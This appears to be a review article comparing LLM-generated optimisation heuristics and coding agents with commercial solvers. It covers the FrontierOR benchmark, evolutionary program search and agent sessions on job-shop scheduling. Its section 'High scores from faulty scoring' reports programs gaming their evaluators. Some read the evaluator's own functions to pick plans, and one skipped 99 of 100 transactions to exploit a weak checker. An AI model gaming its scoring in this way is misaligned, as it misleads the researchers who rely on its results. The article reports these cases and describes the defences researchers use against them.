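FrontierOR limits both Gurobi and the generated programs to one processor core and one thread, which is not how most firms run a solver. Gurobi can spread its search over many cores without extra work from the user, whereas a simple Python heuristic gains nothing from them until somebody rewrites it. The one-core rule therefore probably makes heuristics perform better relative to Gurobi than they would in ordinary use.

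How much Gurobi would gain from more threads depends on the problem, and more threads do not always help. In the November 2026 update of MIPfeas, GAMS stopped fixing the number of threads for most solvers but kept two of them at ten parallel workers. Tests with the developers of those two solvers had found that using more workers did not help and sometimes made the results worse.

Reference times taken from someone else's computer add a difference in hardware to the comparison. *MindOpt Adapter for CPLEX* (2023) lists other solvers' results from a public benchmark website next to new runs of its own product on a similar machine. Small differences in such a table may come from the machines rather than the solvers.

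FrontierOR also leaves Gurobi's main settings at their defaults. GAMS does the same for its solvers, reasonably arguing that developers choose defaults that work across many kinds of problem, that adjusting them by hand is subjective, and that settings tuned to one set of data can do badly when the data change. But under the defaults, Gurobi also devotes effort to proving that a solution is optimal. A planner who only wants the best plan within an hour could set Gurobi to concentrate on finding solutions. In the minor-embedding experiment, which used the same ChatGPT formulation for both settings, switching from the default to NoRel raised the share of solved instances from 54.6% to 72.8% in half the time.

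A solver's runtime depends partly on luck, even with otherwise identical settings. Researchers call this performance variability. During the search, Gurobi often has to choose between options that look equally good. The random seed or the order of the constraints can decide the choice, which can affect how long the search takes. If Gurobi took 100 seconds with one seed and 300 with another, a program that took 200 seconds would lose to the first run and beat the second.

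Kong and colleagues ran every reference with seed 0, so each reference time in the comparison comes from a single run. GAMS also ran each solver once per instance and relies on the number of instances to average out random variation. This is reasonable for averages over hundreds of instances, but not for a single instance. The largest speed-up out of 900 will tend to come from an instance where Gurobi's run was slow by chance, so that instance needs new runs with several seeds before the speed-up means much.

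### Why Gurobi left the public benchmarks

Readers could use an independent ranking to judge how strong a reference Gurobi is, but the best-known public one no longer includes it. Hans Mittelmann, a mathematician at Arizona State University, has run it since about 1998. In his 2023 results, Gurobi solved 227 of MIPLIB's 240 benchmark instances within two hours each, and the runner-up, COPT, solved 212. According to Mittelmann's *Benchmarks for Optimization Software*, Gurobi withdrew in August 2024, and Alibaba's MindOpt followed that December.

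Gurobi's two main reasons were that the sizes of many test sets no longer match good practice, and that the administrators lack the time and resources to validate solutions rigorously and detect over-tuning. Over-tuning, which machine learning has made easier, means adjusting a solver to the published test instances so that it does better on them than on other problems. Gurobi's *How to Benchmark Optimization Solutions the Right Way* advises firms to test solvers on their own models instead, and mentions an internal collection of more than 10,000 customer models.

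Mittelmann responded by keeping a quarter of his linear programs secret. The MIPLIB files are public, so he shuffled the variables and constraints in each instance and simplified it slightly. The problem stays mathematically equivalent, but a solver tuned to the original files should lose its advantage. *Latest Progress in Optimization Software* (Mittelmann, 2024) reports how many of the 240 instances each solver finished before and after the change.

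| Solver | Original files | Shuffled files |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 227 | 181 |
| OptVerse | 222 | 203 |
| COPT | 220 | 217 |
| SCIP | 139 | 128 |

The 46 instances that Taylor lost suggest that Gurobi's concern about over-tuning was justified. They don't prove it, because SCIP, an open-source solver, also lost 11, and some of the losses must come from luck or the simplification step. But the results also weaken Gurobi's argument about resources, since identifying suspicious cases by shuffling the files takes fairly few resources.

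Such rankings can change when a benchmark is rerun. In *Latest Progress in Optimization Software*, presented in October 2025, Mittelmann (2025) reported that OptVerse was slightly ahead of COPT, averaging 117 seconds against 133. He then shuffled the files again with a new seed, and in the March 2026 update of his history of the benchmarks, COPT was well ahead, at 101 seconds against 173. Both solvers may have changed between the runs, so the new shuffle may explain only part of the reversal.

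*Benchmarking Optimization Software* (Mittelmann, 2019), a history first presented at a conference in Dublin, also describes an earlier dispute. In 2018, Gurobi advertised that it was 2.69 times faster than CPLEX and 5.51 times faster than Xpress. The figures came from 99 of MIPLIB's 240 instances, although only the full set is meant to serve as a benchmark. Gurobi apologised at the same conference, but the makers of CPLEX and Xpress had their results removed from all of Mittelmann's comparisons. Mittelmann concluded that users now had to run their own tests, which is close to Gurobi's present advice.

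Gurobi's *Put Our Solver to the Test* still describes public benchmarks as a "very useful perspective" and says that Gurobi wins almost all the major ones. Another Gurobi page refers readers to the Open Energy Benchmark for comparisons with open-source solvers.

Gurobi's licence forbids ordinary customers to publish comparisons with competing products. Similar clauses are why GAMS reports COPT, CPLEX and Xpress only as a group. Academics can publish comparisons of generated programs with Gurobi without approval if they use no other commercial solver. If they add one, such as CPLEX or Xpress, they need permission, and Gurobi asks to review the method but not the results. This may be one reason why so many papers test against a single commercial solver.

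## Programs revised after test runs

In FrontierOR's main test, a language model could repair a program that crashed, but it received no feedback on whether the program's plan was feasible or how the plan compared with Gurobi's. A human programmer would run the program on a few sets of orders, notice a rejected plan and fix the cause. A language model that can do the same doesn't have to get everything right on the first attempt. But it needs instances to test on and a score to improve, and a poor choice of either can lead to a worse program.

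### Evolutionary search

Most systems that revise programs in this way use evolutionary search. The system keeps a pool of programs and their scores. In each round it shows a language model one or more of the better programs and asks for a variant. An evaluator runs and scores the variant, and the system adds it to the pool if the score is good enough. The language model does not change during the search.

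The two simple programs for the bag problem, one packing by value per unit of weight and the other by value alone, could form such a pool. A language model that sees both might write a variant that tries both orders and returns the better packing. At capacity 9 the variant scores 20, the same as packing by value alone, so a search that tests only at that capacity would not rank it higher. At capacity 7 the variant scores 17, while packing by value alone scores 13.

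FunSearch, published in 2024, introduced this kind of search with language models. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes FunSearch as evolving small scoring functions for mathematical constructions and for heuristics for problems such as bin packing. For bin packing, the function rates each open bin for the next item, and the item goes into the bin with the highest rating. Evolution of Heuristics (EoH), also from 2024, evolves each program together with a plain-language description of the idea behind it. It prompts the model for different approaches as well as small changes.

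AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, works on longer programs. The user supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator. According to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), the language model generates edits, each consisting of a piece of the old code and its replacement, and the system applies them to produce the new program. Selecting only by score would soon fill the pool of programs with near-copies of one. To prevent this, AlphaEvolve uses two older techniques, which *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes as ways of balancing diversity and performance. Island models divide the pool into groups that evolve mostly separately. MAP-Elites sorts programs by traits such as length and keeps the best of each kind. OpenEvolve is an open-source system built on the same design.

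In all these systems, fixed rules decide which program to revise and when to test it. *CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) leaves these decisions to coding agents. Several agents work in parallel, each in its own copy of the code, and share their scored attempts, notes and reusable scripts. After five evaluations without progress, an agent receives a reminder to try a fundamentally different approach. On 11 mathematical and computer-systems tasks, a single CORAL agent matched or beat OpenEvolve and two similar systems on every final score, usually after far fewer evaluations. This comparison somewhat overstates CORAL's efficiency, because its agents can also run their own tests, which are not counted as evaluations.

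### FrontierOR's fifty hard tasks

Kong and colleagues tested OpenEvolve, EoH and CORAL on FrontierOR's 50 Hard tasks. All three started from the same one-shot programs by Claude Fable 5, the model with the best one-shot score on these tasks. GPT-5.6-Sol then revised the programs, with a limit of 20 candidates per task.

The researchers used one of each task's five large instances for development, choosing the one with the median Gurobi runtime, and held out the other four for the final test. A candidate program first had to pass the tiny instance. It could then run on the development instance for as long as Gurobi had taken, up to an hour. An infeasible solution scored zero, a solution more than 1% worse than Gurobi's earned partial credit, and a solution within 1% also earned a bonus for speed. The model received the gap to Gurobi, the relative runtime and a list of the constraints that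 the checker had found violated.

The table gives the results in percent. QTE again counts only solutions within 1% of Gurobi's or better that took no longer.

| Programs | Feasible, development | QTE, development | Feasible, held out | QTE, held out | 95% interval for held-out QTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting programs | 66 | 50 | 65 | 51 | 38.5 to 63.5 |
| OpenEvolve | 96 | 96 | 89 | 76 | 66.5 to 83.5 |
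| EoH | 98 | 94 | 93 | 76 | 67.5 to 84.0 |
| CORAL | 100 | 98 | 96 | 78 | 68.5 to 86.0 |

Revision clearly helped, raising QTE on the held-out instances by about 25 percentage points, with the 95% interval for the gain above ten points for each framework. The revised programs even did somewhat better than the reimplemented expert algorithms from the source papers, which reached 67% on the Hard tasks when Kong and colleagues scored them against Gurobi. However, the expert algorithms were not similarly tuned on a development instance, and their speed on these tasks adds little to their QTE.

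The gains on the development instances were nearly twice as large. The starting programs scored about the same on both sets, so the development instances were not easier. The difference comes from overfitting, because the search chose each program by its result on a single instance, and some of the choices suited only that instance. The 94% to 98% is therefore weak evidence of how the programs would do on future orders.

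The experiment does not show that any of the three frameworks is better than the others. CORAL leads OpenEvolve by four of the 200 held-out instances, and the intervals overlap almost completely. The intervals account only for the choice of tasks, not for the different programs that another run of the same search could produce. In an earlier version of *FrontierOR*, with GPT-5.3-Codex and 30 attempts, EoH improved little and CORAL did best. With the newer model, EoH is level with OpenEvolve. FrontierOR's researchers gave all three frameworks the same evaluator and number of candidates, and they disclose that several of them also helped develop CORAL.

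In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) measured how much such rankings depend on the number of runs. They ran three search methods 40 times each on five tasks, with 200 iterations per run. On one task, planning cheap data transfers between cloud computing centres, a method called EvoX ranked last by its average single run but first by the best of its 40 runs. OpenEvolve fell from second to last.

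FrontierOR's experiment also does not show how much of the gain comes from the feedback. It compares up to 20 candidates with one starting program, and choosing the best of 20 independent programs would also have raised the score. In CO-Bench, picking the best of 64 independent programs produced about three quarters of the improvement that repeated refinement did. Feedback probably matters more on FrontierOR, because the checker's messages identify violated constraints and can resolve an ambiguity in the task description.

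### A better schedule and a program that ran out of time

In the scheduling task bierwirth2017, the starting program returned feasible schedules on all four held-out instances, but they were 8.4% to 13.5% worse than Gurobi's. The revised program builds a first schedule with a dispatching rule, which picks the next job whenever a machine becomes free. It then improves the order of the jobs by local search and refines the result with a MIP. All four of its schedules were better than Gurobi's, and the task's QTE rose from 0% to 100%.

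Other gains of the same size involved less algorithm design. In a hub-location task, the starting program failed because the objective value it reported did not match its own solution. The revised program recalculates the value at the end and passes on all four instances. Either improvement would be useful to a firm, but correcting a reported value is little evidence that a model can invent a better search.

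On the task delage2022, by contrast, revision made the result worse. The starting program passed on all four held-out instances. Its replacement works with cutting patterns, which are ways of cutting one piece of material into the items ordered. It passed on the development instance but ran past the one-hour limit on every held-out instance, so QTE fell from 100% to 0%. The number of possible patterns grows very quickly with the number of items, which may be why the program finished in time on the development instance but not on the others. The speed bonus may also have contributed, since it rewards speed on the development instance and does not penalize fragility.

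QTE rose on 21 to 23 tasks with each framework, but fell on nine with OpenEvolve, ten with EoH and seven with CORAL. In a task about assigning ships to berths, the starting program passed on all four held-out instances and failed only on the development instance. Revision cut the gap on the development instance from 9.5% to 2.5%, which still fails, and made the solutions to three of the held-out instances too poor to pass. Testing on a second instance would probably have caught many of these regressions. *FrontierOR* recommends broader development checks and a feasible fallback solution that the program has already verified.

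QTE can also stay the same when solutions improve. On one task that combines inventory and delivery planning, revision reduced the average gap from 34.3% to 7.0%, but QTE stayed at zero because no solution came within 1%.

### Inventory, queues and product ranges

*LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (Baek, August 2026) is much more favourable to one-shot language models. Baek gave four models a mathematical description of each problem and a sandbox for running Python. For most problems, a model had an hour of computing time, which it could divide among up to 50 runs. It had no solver such as Gurobi and no hints about methods.

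The problems came from three fields. In inventory control, a shop decides how much to order each period while earlier orders are still on their way. In queueing, the decision is which line of jobs shared servers should work on next. In assortment optimisation, a seller chooses which products to offer, knowing that customers may switch from one to another. In the more demanding version of the test, the model wrote one program for a whole class of problems without access to the test instances. The target time for the program to prepare a solution was 30 seconds per instance.

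Baek compared each result with the best method the source paper reported for that instance. GPT-5.6-Sol's programs were more than 0.1% worse on only three of the 47 inventory and queueing instances and on none of the 3,393 assortment instances. The assortment count overstates the achievement a little, because in 628 of those instances customers' preferences divide the products into only two types, and simple enumeration finds the optimum. The programs also did well on newly generated instances, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the results.

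The inventory program shows what kind of algorithm this was. It first estimates how much stock will remain just before a new order arrives, as an average m and a standard deviation s. It then orders

q = T − m − γs,

rounded to a whole number and kept between zero and the maximum order. T is a target stock level. The program chooses T and γ for each instance by simulating many periods of demand, which takes about three seconds. Suppose T is 30, m is 12, s is 4 and γ is −0.5. The shop then orders 30 − 12 + 2 = 20 units. If the remaining stock were less certain, with s equal to 8, it would order 22.

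On the instances with delivery times of five to ten periods, this program's costs were about 2.5% to 4% below those of the best method in the source paper. Without its last term, the formula is a previously published rule that the source paper had not tested. Baek tuned both versions and found that the extra term lowered costs by only 0.45% on average, so most of the saving seems to come from choosing a good existing rule. In one family of queueing problems, GPT-5.6-Sol's program beat a neural network trained separately for each instance by 5% on average, but an older family of rules did just as well once Baek had tuned it.

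Some programs performed well without test runs. Baek repeated some of the requests but gave the model no computing time, so it had to write its program without running anything. The new inventory program still beat the best method from the source paper at all six delivery times, and the average assortment results did not change at the reported precision. These programs do their own simulation or search when they receive an instance, so the model did not need to do it beforehand. But in the queueing family where GPT-5.6-Sol had beaten the neural network by 5%, its untested program was 2.4% worse than the network.

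### Why the same model scored 22% on FrontierOR

GPT-5.6-Sol's one-shot programs had a QTE of only 22% on FrontierOR. Most of the loss came from instances where the programs returned no feasible solution, rather than from slow or low-quality solutions. They returned feasible solutions on 34% of the large instances.

In Baek's problems, it is hard to return an infeasible solution. An order has to be a whole number between zero and a maximum, and a product range usually has few constraints beyond a size limit. A program built on a mediocre idea therefore still produces a result that Baek can compare. A FrontierOR program may have to satisfy dozens of interlocking rules for tens of thousands of variables, and omitting one rule can make it fail on all five instances. Baek also reran requests that produced unusable programs, although this was rarely necessary.

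Baek gave the models the full mathematics, while FrontierOR gives them prose. Kong and colleagues tested whether this difference matters by adding the formulation to the prompt for 50 tasks with five other models, and found no consistent benefit. Average QTE fell from 28.6% to 27.5%, with Claude Fable 5 gaining nine points and GPT-5.3-Codex losing almost eight. Changes of this size may be partly chance, because each model wrote only one program per task. Still, the result suggests that many programs fail even when the model has the correct formulation.

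The problems also differ in how well known they are and in which methods the programs were compared with. Researchers have long studied inventory rules and queueing policies, and a good program can be a short formula with two tuned numbers. When Baek asked for a single program to handle every type of queueing network, GPT-5.6-Sol returned a generic rule whose cost on one small network was almost twice the optimum. On the larger inventory instances, the programs were compared with simple rules that had a few tuned numbers, which is a weaker baseline than running Gurobi for an hour.

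Claude Fable 5 did better than GPT-5.6-Sol on FrontierOR but was less reliable in Baek's study, so neither result gives a general ranking of the models. GPT-5.6-Sol's own first attempts had a QTE of 9% on FrontierOR's Hard tasks, but once it had feedback, it raised the QTE of Fable 5's programs from 51% to as much as 78%. Its low one-shot score therefore doesn't mean that it can't work on these problems.

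### High scores from faulty scoring

A search keeps programs that score well, even when the score comes from a mistake in the evaluator. Such a program is an isolated error in one-shot generation, but a search bases later variants on it. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a single inflated score can dominate the pool and make the rest of the search meaningless.

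Oved and colleagues found a faulty checker in a scheduling task with 100 database transactions. It checked that the schedule was in a valid form but not that it included every transaction. The highest-scoring program scheduled one transaction, skipped the other 99, and scored about four times the previous best. Only two of the 40 runs of that search method found this shortcut, so a team that ran the method once would probably have missed the fault. Held-out instances would not have exposed it either, because the same checker would have accepted the shortcut on them.

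That fault is a missing constraint, the most familiar error in this field, but here it is in the checker. Other faults concern what a program can access while it runs. In *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026), some of the programs that Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote for a data-transfer task searched for the evaluator's functions and used them to pick the best plan. The researchers discarded every score above 0.015, because genuine programs levelled off at about 0.01. This cut-off is easy to apply, but it would also discard a genuine program that scored above 0.015 and keep any cheating program that scored below it.

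Similar problems can arise when an evaluator relies on the objective value or running time that a program reports. One of DeepSeek-R1's one-shot programs for FrontierOR reported an objective value about 11% better than its solution's actual value, apparently by mistake. A search that relied on reported values would have favoured that program and copied its error. FrontierOR's checker recomputes the objective value from the solution, and the evaluator times the whole program from outside.

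CORAL hides the grading code from its agents and runs it in a separate process. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* adds a second agent that reads each successful candidate and bars suspicious ones from further use, though such a reviewer can also miss faults. Sometimes the score itself needs to change; *MadEvolve* (2026), which describes a system for cosmology, reports that redesigning the evaluator effectively ended the problem.

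For planning problems, the solver's bound is another check, but often a weak one. The median MIP gap for FrontierOR's unfinished Gurobi runs was 24.3%. With a gap that large, a faulty program could appear to cut costs by more than a fifth without violating the bound.

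## Coding agents against commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop instances

FrontierOR's searches stopped after 20 candidate programs per task. A coding agent can also work on one problem for hours, studying the data and writing solvers until one works. In *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances*, Albrecht, Frazzon and colleagues (2026) let agents do this on scheduling problems, most of which had no proved optimum. The agents ran Anthropic's models in Claude Code and could use only open-source tools and their own code. On ten large instances, a program that one agent wrote in under two hours found better schedules than two commercial solvers given the same time on the same computer. But a method based on one of those solvers won on 20 of another 21 instances.

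### Jobs, machines and solvers built for scheduling

In a job shop, each job is a fixed sequence of operations, and each operation occupies a particular machine for a known time without interruption. A machine can handle only one operation at a time. The task is to choose start times that minimize the makespan, the time at which the last job finishes.

Suppose a workshop has a saw and a drill. Job 1 needs three hours on the saw and then two on the drill, while job 2 needs two hours on the saw and then four on the drill. Job 2 takes six hours even if it never waits, so six is a lower bound on the makespan. The best schedule takes eight hours, with job 2 going first on both machines and job 1 waiting for the drill until hour 6. If job 1 goes first on both, the schedule takes nine hours.

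A MIP for this problem needs a binary variable for each pair of jobs on each machine, to decide which goes first, and big-M constraints to stop the two from overlapping. The study's main instance, tai_100_1000_1, has 100 jobs that each visit 1,000 machines, so it would need almost five million of these variables. Constraint programming solvers avoid them by treating each operation as a block of time and using a built-in constraint that prevents blocks on the same machine from overlapping.

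*Mixed-integer versus Constraint Programming Solvers* (Abreu, 2026) tested several solvers on 80 small job shops of at most 2,000 operations, with five minutes for each. Gurobi found schedules for 81% of them, on average 15.9% longer than the best known. CP Optimizer, IBM's constraint programming solver, found schedules for all 80, on average 1.2% longer than the best known. On tai_100_1000_1, CPLEX, a mixed-integer programming solver like Gurobi, found no schedule in ten minutes. ScheduleOpt no longer tests CPLEX for *JSPLib*, its public record of the best known job-shop results, because of the "poor performance of linear solvers". Hexaly, which sells a competing solver, lists no schedule from Gurobi after six hours on instances ten times as large as tai_100_1000_1.

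Albrecht and colleagues therefore compared the agents' programs with CP Optimizer, Hexaly and OptalCP. ScheduleOpt itself makes OptalCP, which Fernandez Pons and Vilim (2024), in *OptalCP un nouveau moteur d’ordonnancement*, describe as a successor to CP Optimizer. Yuraszeck, Werner and Rossit (2026), in *A Comprehensive Benchmark of Constraint Programming Solvers*, found OptalCP the most robust of four solvers on 332 job-shop instances, though Hexaly did better on the largest. OptalCP and Hexaly are both much harder to beat on job-shop problems than Gurobi would be.

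### Three ways to use an agent

An agent can act as the solver, taking one instance and returning one schedule, and it can discard any code it wrote along the way. It can also write a reusable solver that later runs without a language model, or start from existing solvers and schedules and try to improve them. For a firm that plans every morning, using the agent as the solver is the expensive option, because each plan needs a new session.

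On tai_100_1000_1, Albrecht and colleagues ran 16 sessions without human help, each lasting up to five hours and most using four processor cores. The target was a makespan below 540,000. The best known makespan was 533,080, and the lower bound, which is the length of the longest job, is 522,298. The six sessions with Claude Opus 5 ended with makespans between 527,000 and 533,386, five of them below the best known value. One of the six had received code from an earlier session. Of the ten sessions with Claude Sonnet 5, nine ended with makespans between 535,930 and 554,332, and one stopped after 18 minutes without a schedule.

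The best known value was not very well established. The instance dates only from 2022, and an earlier copy of JSPLib lists a best value of 544,732. OptalCP had therefore already shortened the best schedule by 2%, more than the agents later did.

### Fixing the finish time

In the best session, the agent began conventionally, using a greedy rule to build a schedule with a makespan of 593,321. It then wrote four solvers to shorten the schedule, but the best of them only reached 592,865. After 42 minutes, it stopped minimising the makespan and instead fixed a target T and searched for any schedule that finished by T.

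A target gives every operation a time window. If a job takes L without waiting, it can afford a total delay of T − L. Let e be the time at which an operation would start if its job never waited. Its actual start time s must then satisfy

e ≤ s ≤ e + (T − L).

With a target of eight hours in the workshop, job 1 can wait for three hours and job 2 for two.

| Operation | Length (hours) | Allowed start | Start in the finished schedule |
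|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1, saw | 3 | 0 to 3 | 2 |
| Job 1, drill | 2 | 3 to 6 | 6 |
| Job 2, saw | 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 |
| Job 2, drill | 4 | 2 to 4 | 2 |

If neither job waits, both are on the saw at hour 0 and both are on the drill at hour 3. The program allows such overlaps at first, then gradually removes them. It picks two overlapping operations, evaluates moving either one before or after the other, and makes the move that leaves the least total overlap. In 8% of cases it makes a random move instead, which helps it get unstuck. When an operation moves, its neighbours in the same job also move if necessary, because the windows alone would let job 1 start on the drill at hour 3 while it was still on the saw.

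Once no overlap remains, the program lowers the target and searches again. With a target of seven hours, it would find no schedule because none exists, but it cannot prove that.

This approach suits tai_100_1000_1 unusually well. The machines are idle about 90% of the time, while each job is busy 91% to 99% of the time, so an operation that has to move can usually find free machine time nearby. Total overlap is probably also a better guide for the search than the makespan, which rarely changes when one of 100,000 operations moves. Albrecht and colleagues note that fixed targets with time windows are a known technique in exact job-shop methods. The agent selected a technique that fitted this instance and made it work at a very large scale.

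The first version of the agent's program found a schedule of 540,999 in about a minute, and a faster version reached 527,000 about 77 minutes into the session. The whole session took 101.6 minutes and cost $10.07. The agent slowed the search by starting 28 processes on four cores, so each ran at about a tenth of its normal speed. The researchers later recovered the program from the session's log and ran 12 copies, each on its own core. All 12 beat 527,000 within half an hour.

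### Thirty minutes on the same workstation

Albrecht and colleagues then ran the agent's program, CP Optimizer and Hexaly on one workstation. The table gives the best makespan from three runs on tai_100_1000_1, and its last column gives the distance from the lower bound after 30 minutes on 16 cores.

| Solver | 10 minutes, 1 core | 30 minutes, 1 core | 30 minutes, 16 cores | Above the lower bound (%) |
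|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP Optimizer | 551,319 | 546,035 | 543,034 | 3.97 |
| Hexaly | 541,994 | 541,764 | 539,566 | 3.31 |
| Agent's program | 526,999 | 525,999 | 525,515 | 0.62 |

The instance is one of ten with the same size and generator, and the researchers ran the program unchanged on all ten. With one core and 30 minutes, its makespan averaged 0.73% above the lower bound, compared with 3.60% for Hexaly and 4.49% for CP Optimizer. Its worst run beat the best run of either commercial solver on every instance, so random seeds can't explain the difference. On two instances that JSPLib had listed as open, its makespan equalled the length of the longest job, which proves those schedules optimal.

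The transfer is real but limited, since the other nine instances differ from the original only in their numbers. A firm that schedules the same workshop every day needs this kind of transfer, but a workshop with different rules would probably need a new session.

The most important solver missing from these runs is OptalCP, which set its record of 533,080 in three hours with 16 workers on a different machine. The agent's program reached 533,000 on a single core in 2.7 to 5.1 seconds when it started with that value as its target. Choosing this target did not require knowing the record, because the researchers' rule for the whole family, which sets the first target about 2% above the lower bound, also gives 533,000 here. Measuring OptalCP's deficit at equal time would still require running it on the same workstation.

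The study ran CP Optimizer and Hexaly with their makers' standard job-shop models at default settings, as most customers would. It therefore compared a specialised formulation with a standard one, much as EfficientOpt did, and part of the agent's advantage may come from the formulation rather than the search. The study did not give the commercial solvers a fixed target with time windows, and an expert who did so, or who tuned their settings, might narrow the gap.

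The choice of instances also favoured the agents. Albrecht and colleagues looked for large, unsolved problems, on which commercial solvers were often far from the bound. They acknowledge that artificial instances can have a regular structure, such as the mostly idle machines here, and that industrial problems are often messier and have additional constraints.

The best of the 16 sessions cost $10.07. All 16 together took 48 hours and cost at least $167. The 30-minute limit in the table excludes the time spent writing the program. A firm that paid for a single Opus session could expect a result near the median of 531,403, which would still have beaten the old record. It is less clear whether the firm would also get a program that worked on the other nine instances, because the researchers tested only the best session's program on them.

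All of the agents used Anthropic's models. Baek's good results with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol suggest that Anthropic's models are not the only ones that can design algorithms, but those results were for inventory rules and queueing policies, which are very different from a job shop with 100,000 operations.

### Twelve sessions on one flexible job shop

In a flexible job shop, an operation can run on any of several machines, and the schedule assigns each operation to one. Albrecht and colleagues used a set of 60 flexible job-shop instances that Behnke and Geiger published in 2012. One of them, behnke16, has 100 jobs and 500 operations. Its best known makespan was 412 and its lower bound was 391.

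Twelve sessions with Claude Opus 5 worked on behnke16 without human help. Their final schedules ranged from 404 to 479, with a median of 418. Only two beat the best known schedule of 412, so a single session would have had about a one in six chance of improving on it. Four of the five worst sessions stopped early. One ended because of an error in the connection to the model, but in the other three the agent quit after using 4% to 7% of its time, although most of the twelve sessions had an explicit target of 411.

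The agent that reached 404 identified the instance as a three-stage production line. Every job starts on one of four machines, passes through a group of 12, and finishes on one of another four, which are the bottleneck. The agent wrote a tabu search, a local search that temporarily forbids undoing recent moves, and had it reassign the first and last stages after every move.

An earlier copy of ScheduleOpt's *FJSPLib*, the companion library for flexible job shops, gives a lower bound of 327 for behnke16, so the schedule of length 404 could have been up to about 24% longer than the optimum. With the later bound of 391, it can be at most about 3% longer.

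In another session, people set goals and reviewed results while an agent wrote a reusable tabu search for flexible job shops. The researchers compared it with the commercial solvers on all 60 instances for two minutes each, and on the 32 unsolved ones for 20 minutes. The table shows the average percentage by which the makespans exceeded the best known values.

| Solver | All 60 instances, 2 minutes | 32 unsolved instances, 20 minutes |
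|---|---|---|
| Agent's tabu search | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| CP Optimizer | 1.42 | 0.79 |
| Hexaly | 2.85 | 2.01 |

The tabu search's lead over CP Optimizer is much smaller here than on the job shops. In the 20-minute runs, it was better on 19 instances, tied on nine and worse on four. The overall pattern is fairly convincing, but most of the individual wins are not, because each result comes from a single run and a difference of one or two time units is within the normal variation between runs. CP Optimizer also set a new best value on one instance, which the tabu search did not match.

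### Where the vehicles stopped mattering

The third problem adds two vehicles to the flexible job shop. All jobs start at a loading station, and the vehicles carry them from machine to machine. Claude Opus 5.5 worked on this problem in one long session. The researchers supplied goals, feedback and published papers but wrote no solver code.

The agent developed its program mainly on MKT10, the largest of a set of ten instances. It found that the vehicles were almost never idle in good schedules, so the problem was mostly one of vehicle routing. It then wrote a simulated annealing program that used moves from routing, such as exchanging the ends of two routes. By the researchers' count, the program improved the best valid published makespan on seven of the ten instances, including a cut from 525 to 499 on MKT10. Luck played little part in these improvements, since 61 of 70 runs beat the earlier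 values when the researchers ran the final program ten times on each of the seven instances.

The same program did poorly on 21 instances based on work by Chambers and Barnes, where machining takes much longer than driving. A published CP Optimizer method by Meng and colleagues beat it on 20 instances and tied it on the other. The agent's makespans were up to 6.5% longer than the best valid published values. On these instances, the chain of events that determines the makespan consists entirely of machine operations, so rerouting vehicles cannot shorten it. Developing the program mainly on MKT10 probably made it too specialized, as with FrontierOR's single development instances.

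### Published makespans that no schedule can reach

The count of seven improvements on the MKT instances depends on rejecting some earlier results. Albrecht and colleagues showed that four published makespans are shorter than any feasible schedule.

| Instance | Published makespan | New lower bound | Agent's makespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| MKT01 | 153 | 167 | 173 |
| MKT04 | 213 and 225 | 235 | 238 |
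| MKT05 | 251 | 285 | 286 |

Earlier lower bounds counted only the trips on which a vehicle carries a job. But jobs never return to the loading station, so a vehicle that has delivered one must drive back empty to fetch another. MKT01 has ten jobs and two vehicles. Each vehicle can start with a job already waiting beside it, which leaves at least eight empty trips. The new bound, a time that no schedule can beat, adds the shortest possible empty trips to the loaded ones, divides the total between the two vehicles, and allows for the work that remains after the last deliveries.

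Claude Opus 5.5 derived this bound, so it needed checking. The researchers checked the proof and reimplemented the bound independently, and two solvers agreed on its value for all 51 instances. The bound never exceeded the makespan of any schedule they had verified.

A bound like this proves that a value is impossible for the public instance file, but it doesn't prove that anyone cheated. The value of 225 for MKT04 probably comes from different data, because the lower bound in the same publication doesn't match the public file either. The other three values come from a 2025 study that published no schedules, so they are harder to explain.

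The same 2025 study contains an error of this kind, a makespan of 816 for the Chambers–Barnes instance mt10xyzt with vehicles. ScheduleOpt lists 847 as the proved optimum for that instance without vehicles, and having to wait for a vehicle can't make a schedule shorter.

Two published schedules for MKT05 also assign an operation to a machine that the instance file doesn't allow for it. Rejecting impossible values helps the agents' record. If the researchers had accepted every published number, the agent's program would have beaten all of them on five MKT instances instead of seven. The exclusions still seem right, since anyone can check them by recalculating the bounds and replaying the faulty schedules.

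Albrecht and colleagues checked their own results at least as strictly. They wrote a separate checker for each type of problem, sharing no code with the solvers, because they did not trust the agents' checkers. They tested that these checkers rejected deliberately corrupted schedules. They also list every agent session on these instances, including those that failed or were abandoned, which revealed the spread from 404 to 479. Memorised solutions can't explain the new best values, because nobody had published schedules that good.

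### Agents that improve earlier solvers

In October 2026, the researchers let agents continue from the best programs and schedules so far. Claude Opus 5.5 spent 24 hours on the ten large job-shop instances. It set the target directly to the lower bound, narrowed the time windows by working out which start times were still possible, and made the random moves smaller. The revised program solved two more of the ten instances to optimality, each in only one run out of 34.

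The agent also noticed small idle gaps in the earlier schedules, which probably occurred because the old program stopped as soon as a schedule met its target. Starting every operation as early as possible closed the gaps and lowered the result for tai_100_1000_1 to 525,389.

Claude Fable 5.1 spent 13.5 hours on the flexible job shops. It reached the lower bound on six unsolved instances, each time by having CP-SAT, the solver in OR-Tools, search for a schedule with a fixed or capped makespan. With a standard model and two minutes per instance, CP-SAT had averaged 6.42% above the best known values. The comparison is uneven because Claude's run was longer, but it supports the suspicion that a general solver can also improve a good deal when given a target makespan.

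This campaign produced new best values on 18 flexible job shops, measured against the library as it stood on 11 October. On 9 November, a contributor reported schedules that matched or beat several of the agent's. If the library accepts them, the number of new best values will fall from 18 to eight, and the number of newly solved instances from six to two.

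## Coding agents on open MIPLIB instances

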